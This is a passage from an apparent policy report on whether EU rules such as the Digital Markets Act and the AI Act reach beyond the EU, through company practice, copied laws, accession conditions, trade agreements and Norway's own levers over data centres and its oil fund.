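The DMA restricts how the largest online platforms treat their users and competitors. It covers seven "gatekeepers": Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. In *Selective Confusion*, Picht, Nenadic and colleagues examined whether these companies also made the required changes outside the EU. They read the companies' compliance reports, contracts, blogs and help pages, and checked some of the changes directly.

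Apple, Google and Booking mostly confined the changes they made under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to the EU or the EEA. Microsoft, Meta and ByteDance extended some of theirs to Switzerland, although the DMA does not apply there. When the Commission had opened proceedings over a duty, companies rarely extended their changes for that duty beyond the EEA.

Microsoft's Windows is a clear example. Users everywhere can now uninstall the Camera and Photos apps, but only users in the EEA and Switzerland can uninstall the Edge browser and Bing search. Letting users worldwide uninstall Edge and Bing would hardly be more expensive, but they matter more to Microsoft's business, so *L* is much higher for them.

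Apple and Google applied some of the DMA's data access rules worldwide. Google said it had largely met those rules before the DMA existed, so its compliance is weak evidence that the EU changed its conduct. There is no sign that either company extended the changes to its app store, where the revenue is, beyond the EU.

The study relies mostly on what the companies reported, and they sometimes contradicted themselves. WhatsApp told users in its "European Region", which includes Switzerland, that they could message people on other services, while its terms for those services allowed only users in the EEA. Picht and colleagues also had no access to the companies' internal figures, so their explanation that gatekeepers extend mainly "harmless" duties is plausible but unproven, though it fits Siegmann and Anderljung's earlier guess.

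EU rules can also have an effect abroad even when no company applies them outside the EU. In 2025 an Australian court found that Apple and Google had abused their market power, in a case that Epic Games brought. The judge treated the DMA as a real example of how a more open system handles technical and security questions. Australia had not copied the DMA, but Apple's changes in Europe made it harder to argue that such changes were impossible.

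### Why a safety test reaches further than a product feature

Before releasing a model, a developer might test whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. To sell an untested model in Brazil, the developer would have to train another one at enormous cost, while selling the tested model there costs nothing extra. *D* is therefore very high and *L* is close to zero, the opposite of the app-store case.

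This holds for some of the EU's duties but not for all of them.

| Duty | Could a developer confine it to the EU? |
|---|---|
| Test the model for dangerous capabilities | Only by training a separate model |
| Protect the weights from theft | Hardly, because a thief can use stolen weights anywhere |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, but it would have to maintain two versions |
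| Filter requests to the online service | Yes, by the user's location |
| Wait for test results before release | Yes, by launching elsewhere first |
| Report incidents to a regulator | Yes, by reporting only to the AI Office |

A test also protects people only if the developer acts on the result. Suppose it shows that the model gives useful help with a pathogen. Retraining the model would make Brazilians and Koreans safer too, but a filter only for European users would leave the help available elsewhere. One test also doesn't cover every situation. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Korean, and a developer preparing for a European assessment has little reason to test it in Korean.

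#### The code's signatories and their worldwide frameworks

Most of the leading Western developers, though not Meta, have signed at least the safety chapter of the EU's code. The signatories' safety frameworks mostly apply to a model wherever the company sells it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. None of these three frameworks limits dangerous-capability tests to models that Europeans will use.

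The dates weaken the case for a strong Brussels effect. All three frameworks are older than the code, and Anthropic's appeared before the EU had agreed on any rules for general-purpose models. The code's drafters built on practices that the leading companies already had. The EU may instead have made it harder for those companies to drop the practices and forced laggards to catch up.

American states are imposing similar requirements. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, will require the same and make developers report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, as 김 notes. A developer based in San Francisco therefore has a reason to keep its framework whatever the EU does. The state laws also make it harder to attribute any particular test to the EU's rules, let alone to those of a country that copied them.

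Copying the AI Act could matter more for a developer that avoids both Europe and the United States. A Chinese company that offered a model as an online service only in Asia could escape the EU's model duties, and a Vietnamese law requiring safety tests might then be the first to apply to it. But Vietnam's current law doesn't require them.

Governments can also use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models without passing a law. *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델 실천강령 안내서* (최, 송 and colleagues), a guide from South Korea's AI Safety Institute, translates and explains the code for Korean readers. A Korean developer that wants to sell in Europe can already use the guide, which doesn't require anyone to fill out a second set of forms.

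### Would copies hold the line if the EU retreated?

Supporters of copying can argue that it locks in a minimum standard. If the EU repealed its duty to report serious incidents, South Korea's 24-hour rule would remain. Kim Kyeong-man, the Korean deputy minister responsible, defended Korea's Act similarly, saying, "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going." Parliament can raise a fine or lower a threshold in an existing law faster than it can write a new one.

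If the EU abandoned its model rules, the laws in California and New York would probably do more to keep developers to their current practices than all the copies of the AI Act combined. Vietnam and Kazakhstan put no duties on frontier developers, and Brazil's proposed duties are still in a bill. A fine of $20,000 would not persuade a developer to continue an expensive test that the EU had stopped requiring.

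Copying can also spread the EU's delays. South Korean officials said they might extend the grace period depending on how international standards and market conditions develop. The EU has already postponed its high-risk rules by more than a year, which gives any ministry under pressure from industry a precedent for delay.

Mistakes can spread in the same way. Epoch AI warns that a fixed computation threshold will either catch a large number of models or need raising over time. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold, but every country that copied it would have to notice the change and decide whether to follow. Most of what countries have copied concerns high-risk uses, where the EU's own rules are late and untested. South Korea has already had trouble in this area, and in November 2026 the lawyer Kang Ji-won complained that it was still unclear which companies had to meet which duties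 (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

Imperfect copies of the AI Act also make frontier developers spend more on lawyers without doing any more testing. Eichen warns companies that South Korea's categories of developer and operator don't match the EU's, so they can't assume that their European compliance work will be enough. South Korea does let companies reuse a comparable EU assessment when they examine how a high-impact system affects fundamental rights, and it could do the same for safety reports on frontier models.

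Countries have good reason to copy a few of the AI Act's duties, but little reason to copy the whole Act. Reporting incidents, providing access to the safety report and appointing a local representative take developers little effort. Without a local legal duty, developers can give the incident reports and safety report only to the EU. Copying the rules on recruitment software may protect job applicants, but enforcing them takes up staff that a small ministry could use to read safety reports.

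Australia's plan is closer to this selective approach than Vietnam's law, but it would also require an independent assessment, which is a greater burden on developers than a report. Australia has about 27 million people, and its experience could show whether frontier developers will accept such a condition in a mid-sized market or launch elsewhere first.

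## What do trade agreements and accession conditions compel?

Countries that want to join the EU must adopt the AI Act as a condition of membership. Trade agreements rarely require AI safety rules, and some limit what a safety regulator can ask for.

### What candidates for EU membership must adopt

Serbia, Montenegro, Ukraine and Moldova can ask for extra time on particular EU rules, but they can't negotiate the content. The Commission reports on each candidate every year across 33 negotiating chapters. It rates the country's overall preparation and recent progress separately on each chapter, according to European Western Balkans' *European Commission reports* (2025).

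The AI Act falls mainly under Chapter 10, on digital transformation and media. In its 2025 report, the Commission called Serbia "moderately prepared" in this field and told it to align with the AI Act and several other digital laws, as Mondo's *2025 Enlargement Package in Brussels* reported.

These ratings are too broad to track AI law. Chapter 10 also covers telecoms and broadcasting, so a country can improve its rating without passing any AI rules. Montenegro had no AI law when it provisionally closed the chapter in December 2024. Eleven months later, the Commission told it to speed up alignment with EU digital and media laws, according to CDT's *EC sees progress but also chronic problems in Montenegro* (2025). Montenegro had held the first meeting on its national AI strategy only the month before, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *Constitutive Session of the Working Group*.

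Montenegro may have little time left in its EU accession negotiations. By 4 November 2026 it had provisionally closed 21 chapters and could close the rest by the end of the year if member states agreed (The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026)). On 6 November it closed two more, including the one on free movement of goods (European Commission's *EU and Montenegro close accession negotiations on free movement of goods* (2026)). Ukraine and Moldova began negotiating only in June 2024. In November 2026 the Commission gave one-year roadmaps to Ukraine, Moldova, Montenegro and Albania, but not to Serbia. Ukraine's digital ministry had already announced a two-stage plan in 2023, starting with voluntary tools for companies and ending with a law modelled on the AI Act.

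#### Serbia's draft law and the money behind it

The EU's Growth Plan for the Western Balkans gives Serbia a more immediate reason to legislate than accession does, because it pays governments as they complete agreed reforms. Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri* reported in October 2026 that Serbia had to pass an AI law by the end of the year, along with other reforms, to receive the money. Serbia then had only a working draft, and an election was approaching.

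Serbia's draft AI law closely follows the EU's AI Act. In the broadcaster N1's report *NALED* (2026), Irena Đorđević Šušić of NALED, a Serbian business association, described the draft as a copy of the Act and said the EU would have to approve it. Ana Toskić Cvetinović, of the civil society group Partners Serbia, told Vreme that the drafters had left out some of the parts Serbia needs most. The government would appoint the director of the new AI agency and approve its budget. The draft also omits the role that the Act gives to academics and civil society groups.

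One of her objections is to the defence exemption, which the drafters did copy from the EU's Act. The Act exempts defence because member states regulate it themselves. Serbia has no other level of government to fill that gap, so the exemption leaves military AI outside the law altogether.

Serbia's record suggests that the money can produce legislation more easily than it can create independent regulators. The *First Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026), by the Intersectoral Working Group for the Reform Agenda Monitoring, assessed 34 reform steps due by the end of 2025 and found that Serbia had achieved six. Almost all of those involved technical changes to legislation or a numerical target. The same group's *First Independent Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026) found that Serbia had achieved one of seven steps in digital policy.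 It puts Serbia's total allocation at €1.586 billion.

The EU withheld money. By the end of 2025 Serbia had received only an advance, according to CEP's *Reform Agenda Update* (2026). Mondo's *Serbia to receive 57 million euros from Growth Plan* reported a later payment worth less than 4% of the allocation. Montenegro had completed 12 of its 25 steps and drawn 38% of its money. The payments depend on what governments do, but a government can earn the payment for an AI law by passing one that no independent body will enforce.

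#### Why an adopted Act may have no hold on developers

Even an honest and well-funded Serbian agency would struggle with a frontier developer. Bajčeta, Adamović and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Governance in the EU and Beyond*, compared the regulators of Croatia, Serbia and Montenegro and concluded that candidate countries can hardly enforce EU digital law against the largest companies without the EU's institutions. They warned of "regulatory compression", in which a national government takes on functions that the Commission performs inside the EU.

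The AI Act's duties for AI model providers are an extreme case, because only the Commission can enforce them and it has no such power in Serbia before accession. If the drafters keep the Commission as the enforcer, nobody can enforce the duties until Serbia joins. If they name the Serbian agency instead, an office under the government's control would have to judge whether an American company had tested its model properly for cyberattacks. The most sensible option is probably to adopt the duties now but have them take effect when Serbia joins.

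Joining the EU would extend the AI Office's full powers to Serbia, but it would hardly change AI developers' incentives because the added market is small. Serbia, Montenegro and Moldova together have about ten million people, roughly 2% of the EU's population.

Bajčeta and colleagues propose that the Western Balkan countries join the EU's digital single market before they become members. They think the EU could do this without a new treaty, for instance through annexes to its existing association agreements. Ukraine and Moldova set a modest precedent when they joined the EU's mobile roaming area in January 2026. The Commission's latest enlargement package also proposes stronger gradual integration, according to The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026).

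For frontier AI, the main benefit of early integration would be information. A candidate's regulator could attend the AI Board and learn about incidents years before accession. Binding orders from the AI Office would be harder to arrange, for much the same reasons as in Norway.

### Do conditions in trade agreements change anything?

Trade agreements have included conditions on labour, the environment and human rights since the 1990s. Researchers disagree about how well these conditions work, and much of the disagreement is about timing.

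In 2012 the political scientist Moonhawk Kim found that governments improved labour rights before signing trade agreements with the United States, while the US could still walk away. In 2014 Evgeny Postnikov and Ida Bastiaens found that the EU's partners improved labour rights after their agreements took effect, which they attribute to continuing dialogue and pressure from civil society. They later reported a similar difference between US and EU agreements for environmental clauses.

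All these findings face a selection problem, because a government that already plans to reform is more willing to sign an agreement that requires it. Emilie Hafner-Burton found in 2005 that agreements with enforceable human rights conditions were associated with less repression. Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt found in 2013 that this association largely disappeared once they accounted for which governments chose to sign.

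Individual disputes make it easier to see what a clause did.

| Dispute | What the complaint was about | Time from formal request to outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Guatemala | Poor enforcement of labour law | About 7 years, to June 2017 | The US lost |
| United States and Peru | The independence of Peru's forest inspectorate | 3 months, to April 2019 | Peru restored it |
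| United States and Mexico | A union vote at General Motors' Silao plant | 9 months, to February 2022 | Workers elected an independent union |
| EU and South Korea | Freedom of association and unratified labour conventions | 25 months, to January 2021 | The EU won in part |

The US lost its case against Guatemala because it had to prove that the failures affected trade, and the panel found that it had not. The dispute with Peru ended quickly because the agreement named the inspectorate and required it to be independent, and Peru had plainly moved it into a ministry. In the Silao case, the US could suspend tariff benefits for goods from that one factory, which put pressure directly on the company.

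#### The EU's case against South Korea

The EU's trade agreement with South Korea had applied since 2011, but the EU waited until December 2018 to request formal talks over labour rights. It asked for a panel of experts in July 2019. In January 2021 the panel ruled that South Korean law wrongly kept some self-employed, dismissed and unemployed people out of unions. It rejected South Korea's argument that the labour clauses covered only matters connected to trade.

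The EU lost on the other main point. The agreement required South Korea to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the core conventions of the International Labour Organization, and the panel decided that the country's slow progress barely met this requirement. South Korea amended its union law in December 2020, shortly before the ruling, and ratified three more conventions in April 2021.

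The EU could not impose tariffs under this part of the agreement, so South Korea reformed without facing a trade penalty. The EU's complaint probably helped, but President Moon Jae-in had promised in his 2017 campaign to ratify the conventions. Even this relatively successful case took more than two years, and the EU is a far more important market for South Korea than any jurisdiction that adopts rules it didn't write.

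A safety clause should therefore resemble the Peruvian one more than the South Korean one. For example, it could require the government to maintain an independent office that receives incident reports, which would be easy to check. A promise to "promote safe AI" would be nearly impossible to enforce. But either promise would bind only the government. The Silao method reached a company because the factory's exports received a tariff benefit that the US could remove. A government that buys access to an AI model over the internet has no such benefit to suspend.

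### Can a trade agreement prevent a safety test?

Software companies have long worried that governments will demand their source code, the instructions programmers write, as a condition of entering a market. *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade* describes how US agreements came to ban such demands, and other governments have since adopted the idea. The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore, which includes a ban, entered into force in February 2026 (The Online Citizen, *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement establishing rules for cross-border digital trade*, 2026). The EU finished negotiating a similar agreement with South Korea in March 2025.

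The text appears in Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Digital Trade* (2025). Under Article 11, neither side may "require the transfer of, or access to, the source code of software" as a condition for importing, selling or using it. The article then lists several exceptions:

- A company can hand over code voluntarily, for example under a freely negotiated contract or an open-source licence.
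- Regulators, police, courts and conformity assessment bodies can demand code to investigate or examine whether software complies with the law, before or after it goes on sale. They must protect it against unauthorised disclosure.
- Competition authorities can order access to code to remedy a violation, and the law can require targeted access to keep digital markets open.
- Governments can enforce intellectual property rights and take certain security measures in public procurement.

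The second exception covers laws that pursue legitimate public policy objectives. A footnote says these may include "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence".

#### A test of the clause

Suppose Singapore required a French developer to submit a new model for evaluation before sale. In most tests for dangerous capabilities, evaluators send the model requests and study its answers. They never see the source code, so Article 11 would not apply.

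Evaluators may also want to retrain a copy of the model to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Retraining normally requires access to the weights. Weights are numbers produced by training, not written by programmers, so they are not source code in the ordinary sense. But the agreement does not define source code, and the developer could argue that the term covers weights. Even if the developer won that argument, Singapore could rely on the exception for examinations by regulators.

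Whether an outside evaluator counts as a conformity assessment body depends on how the government appoints it. The agreement's definition includes private organisations that exercise powers delegated by the state, so a private laboratory that Singapore had formally authorised would qualify, but a university team without such a mandate would not. The ban covers only software owned by a person or company from the other party, so an American parent company that owns the model could not rely on Article 11.

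A licence requirement for frontier models could also be permitted. Article 8 bans requiring prior authorisation for a service solely because it is online, but a footnote allows such requirements on other policy grounds, and dangerous capabilities would surely be such a ground.

Consumer and digital rights groups are more worried. BEUC's *Key points on EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) argues that the source code clause may make it harder for regulators to check compliance with the AI Act. EDRi (2025) warns that such clauses "could severely limit the EU's ability to audit" AI systems despite their exceptions. In their *Common statement on the Digital Trade Agreement between the EU and Singapore* (2025), the two groups and the European trade union confederation refused to accept the agreement as a model for later ones. The European Parliament voted against asking the EU's Court of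 Justice to examine the agreement first, according to EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*.

The groups are right about the burden on regulators. A company can use an ambiguous clause to delay an inspection, and a small regulator may give up before the dispute ends. But the wording of this agreement readily allows frontier safety tests, including those under the AI Act, which lets the Commission request access to a model through source code and other technical means.

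Other agreements leave less room. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also protects algorithms expressed in source code, and its exception refers to "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". An inquiry after an incident easily fits that wording, but a rule requiring the code of every new model before release fits it less well.

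### American pressure on digital rules

The United States has put more pressure on digital laws through tariffs than through source code clauses. On 25 August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened to penalise all countries that have digital taxes, laws or regulations, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*. American officials had also suggested an advisory body through which companies could comment on how the EU enforces its Digital Markets Act. The EU agreed in its trade framework with the United States to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but its leaders said its digital laws were not up for negotiation.

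Governments responded to the pressure in different ways.

| Government | Measure in dispute | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3% tax on large digital companies | Withdrew it in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks |
| India | 6% levy on online advertising | Abolished it from April 2025 |
| New Zealand | Proposed digital services tax | Dropped the bill in May 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 2% digital services tax | Kept it in its May 2025 trade deal |
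| Brazil | Court orders and new duties for online platforms | Kept them, and passed a law on children's safety online in September 2025 |
| EU | Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act | Kept both laws, though it delayed some enforcement decisions |

Making concessions gave countries little protection. India faced American tariffs of 50% by the end of August 2025, and Trump broke off talks with Canada again in October, this time over a television advertisement. Brazil stood firm and was also penalised. The US imposed a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because of Brazil's court orders against American platforms, but it lifted the extra tariffs on coffee, beef and other foods in November.

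The measures governments withdrew were all taxes. A finance ministry can compare a tax's revenue with a tariff's cost, and the tariff usually costs more. Brazil's law on children had strong support at home, which made it harder to trade away. A duty to report AI incidents might for the same reason be easier to defend than a tax, especially after an incident that voters remember. New Zealand's case is weaker evidence of American influence than Canada's, because New Zealand's government said it preferred an international solution on tax.

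#### What smaller economies signed

The United States also wrote digital terms into agreements with smaller economies. In October 2025, Malaysia agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and not to make them hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business. It also agreed to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement would jeopardise essential American interests. Cambodia signed a similar agreement on the same day. In November 2025, Switzerland and Liechtenstein agreed a framework that cut the US tariff on their goods to 15% and included a commitment to refrain from digital services taxes.

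South Korea promised that month that its laws on digital services, including rules for online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. Its AI Basic Act still took effect two months later, but the frontier duties were so weakly enforced that Washington had little reason to object.

Promises not to discriminate could be used against safety rules because most frontier developers are American. Critics of the Digital Markets Act already complain that five of the seven companies it covers are American, as the German Marshall Fund notes. An American negotiator could make the same complaint about any law with a high computation threshold. A taker can answer that the threshold also applies to Chinese and European developers, and this answer will be more convincing if the taker has enforced the law against one of them.

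The threat has also lost some of its legal force. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The president still has other tariff powers, including one aimed at unfair trade practices, but several require an investigation first or expire after a fixed period. A small government would have more time to respond than Canada had.

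### Could takers write safety terms into their own agreements?

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are free to try to negotiate safety clauses in trade agreements, because the EEA Agreement does not include the EU's common trade policy. They usually negotiate together with Switzerland through EFTA, whose four members have about 15 million people. Candidates for EU membership have less freedom. The Commission's 2025 report on Serbia says that Serbia's trade agreements must be compatible with EU law and allow Serbia to withdraw from them when it joins the EU, so any safety clause it won might be temporary.

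EFTA has attached unusual conditions to trade agreements before. Under its agreement with Indonesia, which took effect in 2021, Switzerland grants lower tariffs on palm oil only if importers prove it is sustainable with certificates from approved schemes. This condition affects producers directly because a plantation without a certificate loses the lower tariff.

An exact copy for AI would fail because countries don't charge tariffs on models. The EU and Singapore have promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. EFTA would have to offer something else, such as lower tariffs on a partner's farm products, and its negotiators would be giving up a concession that their exporters want to trade for better terms on fish or medicines. EFTA can bargain over matters other than tariffs. Its agreement with India, in force since October 2025, includes a goal of $100 billion in investment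 over 15 years. But Norway's fishing industry seems very unlikely to accept worse terms in return for a provision on model evaluations.

Finding a useful partner is another obstacle. No EFTA state has a free trade agreement with the United States, and after the tariff disputes of 2025 none is in a strong position to demand one that includes safety duties. A safety clause agreed with India or Indonesia would bind governments that host none of the leading developers.

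Britain is a more promising partner because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the UK government runs one of the best-known institutes for testing frontier models. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein already have a trade agreement with Britain, signed in 2021. They could offer Britain experts, money and tests in their own languages, and ask in return for early warning when British evaluators find a serious problem. Britain would probably want to keep some findings confidential, particularly those it obtained through voluntary agreements with developers.

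#### Two clauses worth asking for

The easiest useful clause to negotiate would protect powers that rule-takers may need later. Whenever EFTA negotiates a ban on demanding source code, it could add that the ban does not cover model weights, and that regulators and the evaluators they appoint can test a model before or after release. The EU and Singapore's exceptions are a good starting point. A partner would lose very little by agreeing, so EFTA would not have to concede much in return. EFTA negotiated a digital economy agreement with Singapore in 2025, and it will have more chances to add such a clause as it updates older agreements.

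A second clause could require each government to tell the others about serious incidents that developers report to it. South Korea would be a natural partner because its law requires reports within 24 hours. If a model helped someone attack a hospital in Busan, Norwegian hospitals could hear about it within days. The developer might also give regulators slightly more complete accounts if it knew they compared them.

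Neither clause would make a developer run a new test. A group of takers could go further and agree that each will require the same safety report as a condition of sale. EFTA, Singapore and South Korea have about 73 million people combined, more than Britain. That is a large enough market for a developer to hesitate before leaving, particularly if it already sends the same report to the EU. Once Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had incorporated the AI Act, they could take part only as far as the Act allowed.

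Members of such a group would also need to stick together under American pressure. Malaysia accepted a consultation clause that would give the United States an early chance to object if Malaysia wanted to join.

Most of the information sharing does not need a trade agreement. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed a separate agreement on the digital economy in 2020, and under its article on AI, governments only have to try to promote ethical frameworks. A memorandum between regulators could be more specific and start within months, without tariff concessions or ratification. Governments would need a treaty, or a change in national law, mainly for reports that their confidentiality rules prevent them from sharing.

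## What can a small state do with powers of its own?

Norway needs no partner's consent to decide who gets its electricity, how it votes its shares or what its hospitals buy. Incorporating the AI Act will limit the AI laws parliament can pass, but the state will keep considerable freedom as a supplier, owner and customer. These powers would not let Norway stop a frontier developer from releasing a model, but it could still find faults in models and press developers to fix them, which is probably the best use of its money.

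### What can national law add to the AI Act?

Norway's ministry said in the 2025 consultation that the Act, which harmonises rules across the single market, leaves only limited room for national ones. Legal researchers at the University of Oslo argued in reply that states can still restrict how particular sectors use AI and give more rights to the people it affects (Arnesen, Baste and colleagues, 2025, *Høringssvar - utkast til ny lov om kunstig intelligens*). They pointed out that Italy had already used this freedom, and asked the ministry to explain its limits.

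The Act allows national laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, and stricter laws on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces on camera footage). Norway's data-protection authority proposed a national ban on such identification in October 2025, according to MLex's *Norway's DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025). The government has not adopted the proposal. Police use partly falls outside the EEA Agreement anyway, and the ministry considers real-time facial recognition by police in public places already unlawful in Norway. The Oslo researchers wanted the law to say so explicitly.

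They also found a gap that Norway could fill for patients. The Act's right to an explanation covers certain listed high-risk uses but not AI in medical devices. A patient whose scan an AI system has read may therefore have no right under the Act to learn what part the system played in a decision.

The technology association TEK Norge opposed any specifically Norwegian extensions, arguing that they would raise companies' costs and discourage investment. That is a good argument against a rule that would force companies to redesign a product just for Norway, but a much weaker one against a rule on what the Norwegian police may do with a product they have bought.

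Norway has also acted on AI in working life. On 2 October 2026 the government signed an AI agreement with eight employer and employee organisations (Bevanger, 2026, *Tripartite "superpower" to help roll out AI in Norwegian working life*). The parties promised to cooperate on training and on the responsible use of AI. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that Norway would also keep pushing for stricter controls on the most advanced models, but the agreement itself concerns Norwegian workplaces.

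All these rules bind the organisations that use AI and would have little effect on frontier developers. Liability law could affect developers more. The Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025. The EU directive on defective products covers software but compensates only individuals, so the losses of a hospital or a company fall largely under national law.

Suppose parliament made a developer liable when its model helped an intruder break into a hospital's computers, unless the developer could show that it had tested the model properly. The hospital could sue in Norway and, if it won, use the Lugano Convention, a European treaty on court judgments, to enforce the award against the developer's assets in Ireland. The law would cost the state little and might lead developers to keep better records of their tests. But damages in Norway are usually modest, and the hospital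 would have to prove that the intruder could not have broken in without the model. The developer could also argue that the law was in effect a testing duty, which the Act does not let Norway impose.

Protecting whistleblowers would also cost little. Norway's Working Environment Act already protects employees who report wrongdoing, and Nkom could open a confidential channel for reports about frontier models. But most people with something to report work in places like San Francisco and London, where Norway could not protect them from dismissal.

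### Could data centres come with safety conditions?

Cheap hydropower has attracted several large data centres to Norway. The table draws mainly on *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet* (Viseth, 2026), which puts Norway's record electricity consumption at about 25,000 megawatts (MW).

| Site | Company | Capacity | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik | Nscale | 230 MW | Under construction |
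| Skien | Google | 240 MW in the first stage | Under construction |
| Hamar | Green Mountain, for TikTok | 150 MW | In use |
| Hemnes | Nscale | Up to 1,000 MW | Proposed |

Nscale is a British company partly owned by the Norwegian group Aker, one of its major owners. Fenstad (2026) reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that by September 2026 Nscale's contractor in Narvik had signed contracts for buildings with 100 MW of capacity, to be finished in 2027, and named OpenAI as the customer. Nscale's proposal for a gigawatt data centre in Hemnes is much less certain. Valle (2026) reported in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* that the queue for power was already full and that others would have to drop out before the project could get any.

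Iceland also has cheap renewable power and a cool climate, and companies such as Verne and atNorth run data centres there. But aluminium smelters already use well over half of the country's electricity, which limits how much a frontier developer could get.

The Norwegian sites are large by national standards but small compared with a developer's total capacity. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 1,900 MW of computing capacity in 2025. The whole Narvik site would equal 12% of that, and the part under contract about 5%. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bloomberg* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to take about 460 MW from Nscale at a single site in West Virginia, twice Narvik's planned capacity.

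#### What a condition could require

Norway could attach conditions to data centres at several points. Municipalities decide on land use, the state-owned grid company Statnett allocates connections, and the state-owned producer Statkraft sells long-term power contracts. Data-centre operators must also register with Nkom, which has a role in their security, according to Nkom's *Internet in Norway* (2026). In Iceland, the state-owned Landsvirkjun produces most of the electricity.

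A condition requiring developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities would probably conflict with the AI Act once Norway had incorporated it. Conditions on the data centre and its operator would be easier to defend. Norway could require the operator to tell Nkom which developers use the site and whether they train models there, to protect stored weights against theft, and to report break-ins. The grid company probably couldn't rank applicants by safety without a new law, and the same terms would have to apply to Norwegian and foreign companies.

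These duties would require a few inspectors at Nkom and some paperwork from the operator. Norway would lose more from any project that went elsewhere, and customers do move. *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* (Røise, 2026) reports that Microsoft pulled out as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre after several delays. *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can cancel part of its West Virginia agreement if Nscale misses a delivery deadline. A slow permit could therefore lose Nscale a customer without changing any of the developer's safety practices.

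A developer would find it harder to leave once its chips were in place, and hardest in the middle of a training run. The state would have most power then, but imposing new terms would deter the next investor, so the state would do better to announce its conditions before construction starts. According to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*, the energy group Nordkraft is Nscale's partner in running the Narvik site. Nordkraft would also have a commercial reason to resist anything that drove customers away.

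The best opportunity may be a less familiar site at Glomfjord, where Nscale is building a data centre for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. The project was six months late in October 2026. ByteDance also develops large AI models, and no company based in China was on the first list of signatories to the EU's safety code. American export controls limit the chips ByteDance can get in China, so it may find capacity abroad harder to replace than OpenAI would. A duty to protect model weights at Glomfjord could therefore add to existing safeguards if ByteDance keeps its most capable models there, though it may use the site only for TikTok.

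### Can Norway's oil fund vote for safer AI?

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) runs the Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. According to Equibles' *NORGES BANK*, the fund held about $198 billion in the five companies below at the end of 2025. The last column gives the fund's share of each company's votes, based on approximate vote totals.

| Company | Value of the holding | Share of votes |
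|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $62 billion | About 1.4% |
| Microsoft | $51 billion | About 1.4% |
| Amazon | $33 billion | About 1.3% |
| Alphabet, voting shares only | $31 billion | About 0.7% |
| Meta | $22 billion | About 0.6% |

The fund has less say at Alphabet and Meta because their founders hold shares with ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* lists 14.18 billion votes in total, and the fund's 97.6 million voting shares carry 0.69% of them. The fund also held 74.8 million non-voting Alphabet shares by mid-2026, according to HoldingsIntel's *NORGES BANK's holdings in ALPHABET INC*.

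NBIM has asked for much of what a safety regulator would want. *Responsible artificial intelligence*, a 2023 statement by its chief executive, Tangen, and its head of governance, Ihenacho, says companies should be able to explain how they trained and tested their systems. It calls for regular independent audits, and for extra controls on systems that pose particularly severe risks. It also says the fund would benefit from comprehensive regulation of AI.

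#### How the fund voted at Alphabet

The table shows the fund's votes at Alphabet's shareholder meeting on 5 June 2026, as NBIM disclosed them, and the results reported in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The last column gives that article's estimate of the result without the shares that carry ten votes each, most of which belong to the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

| Shareholder proposal | Fund's vote | Support | Estimate without ten-vote shares |
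|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | For | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on customer data and privacy risks | For | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Against | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on the data used to develop AI | Against | 12.2% | 37.6% |

The board opposed all five proposals, and they all failed. None included a request that Alphabet test models for dangerous capabilities or delay a release. The privacy proposal came closest to addressing how others use powerful AI, because its backers wanted to know how Google oversees governments that use its cloud and AI services. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reported that the investors behind the proposal expected to lose but hoped the pressure would lead to a review.

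If the fund cast all its votes, it supplied about 13% of the support for that proposal, a large contribution from one shareholder but too small to affect the outcome. The fund also could not have secured the proposal on AI oversight a second vote. Under American rules, a proposal needs 5% support in its first year to return the next, and the fund's votes would have raised support for this one only to about 4.5%.

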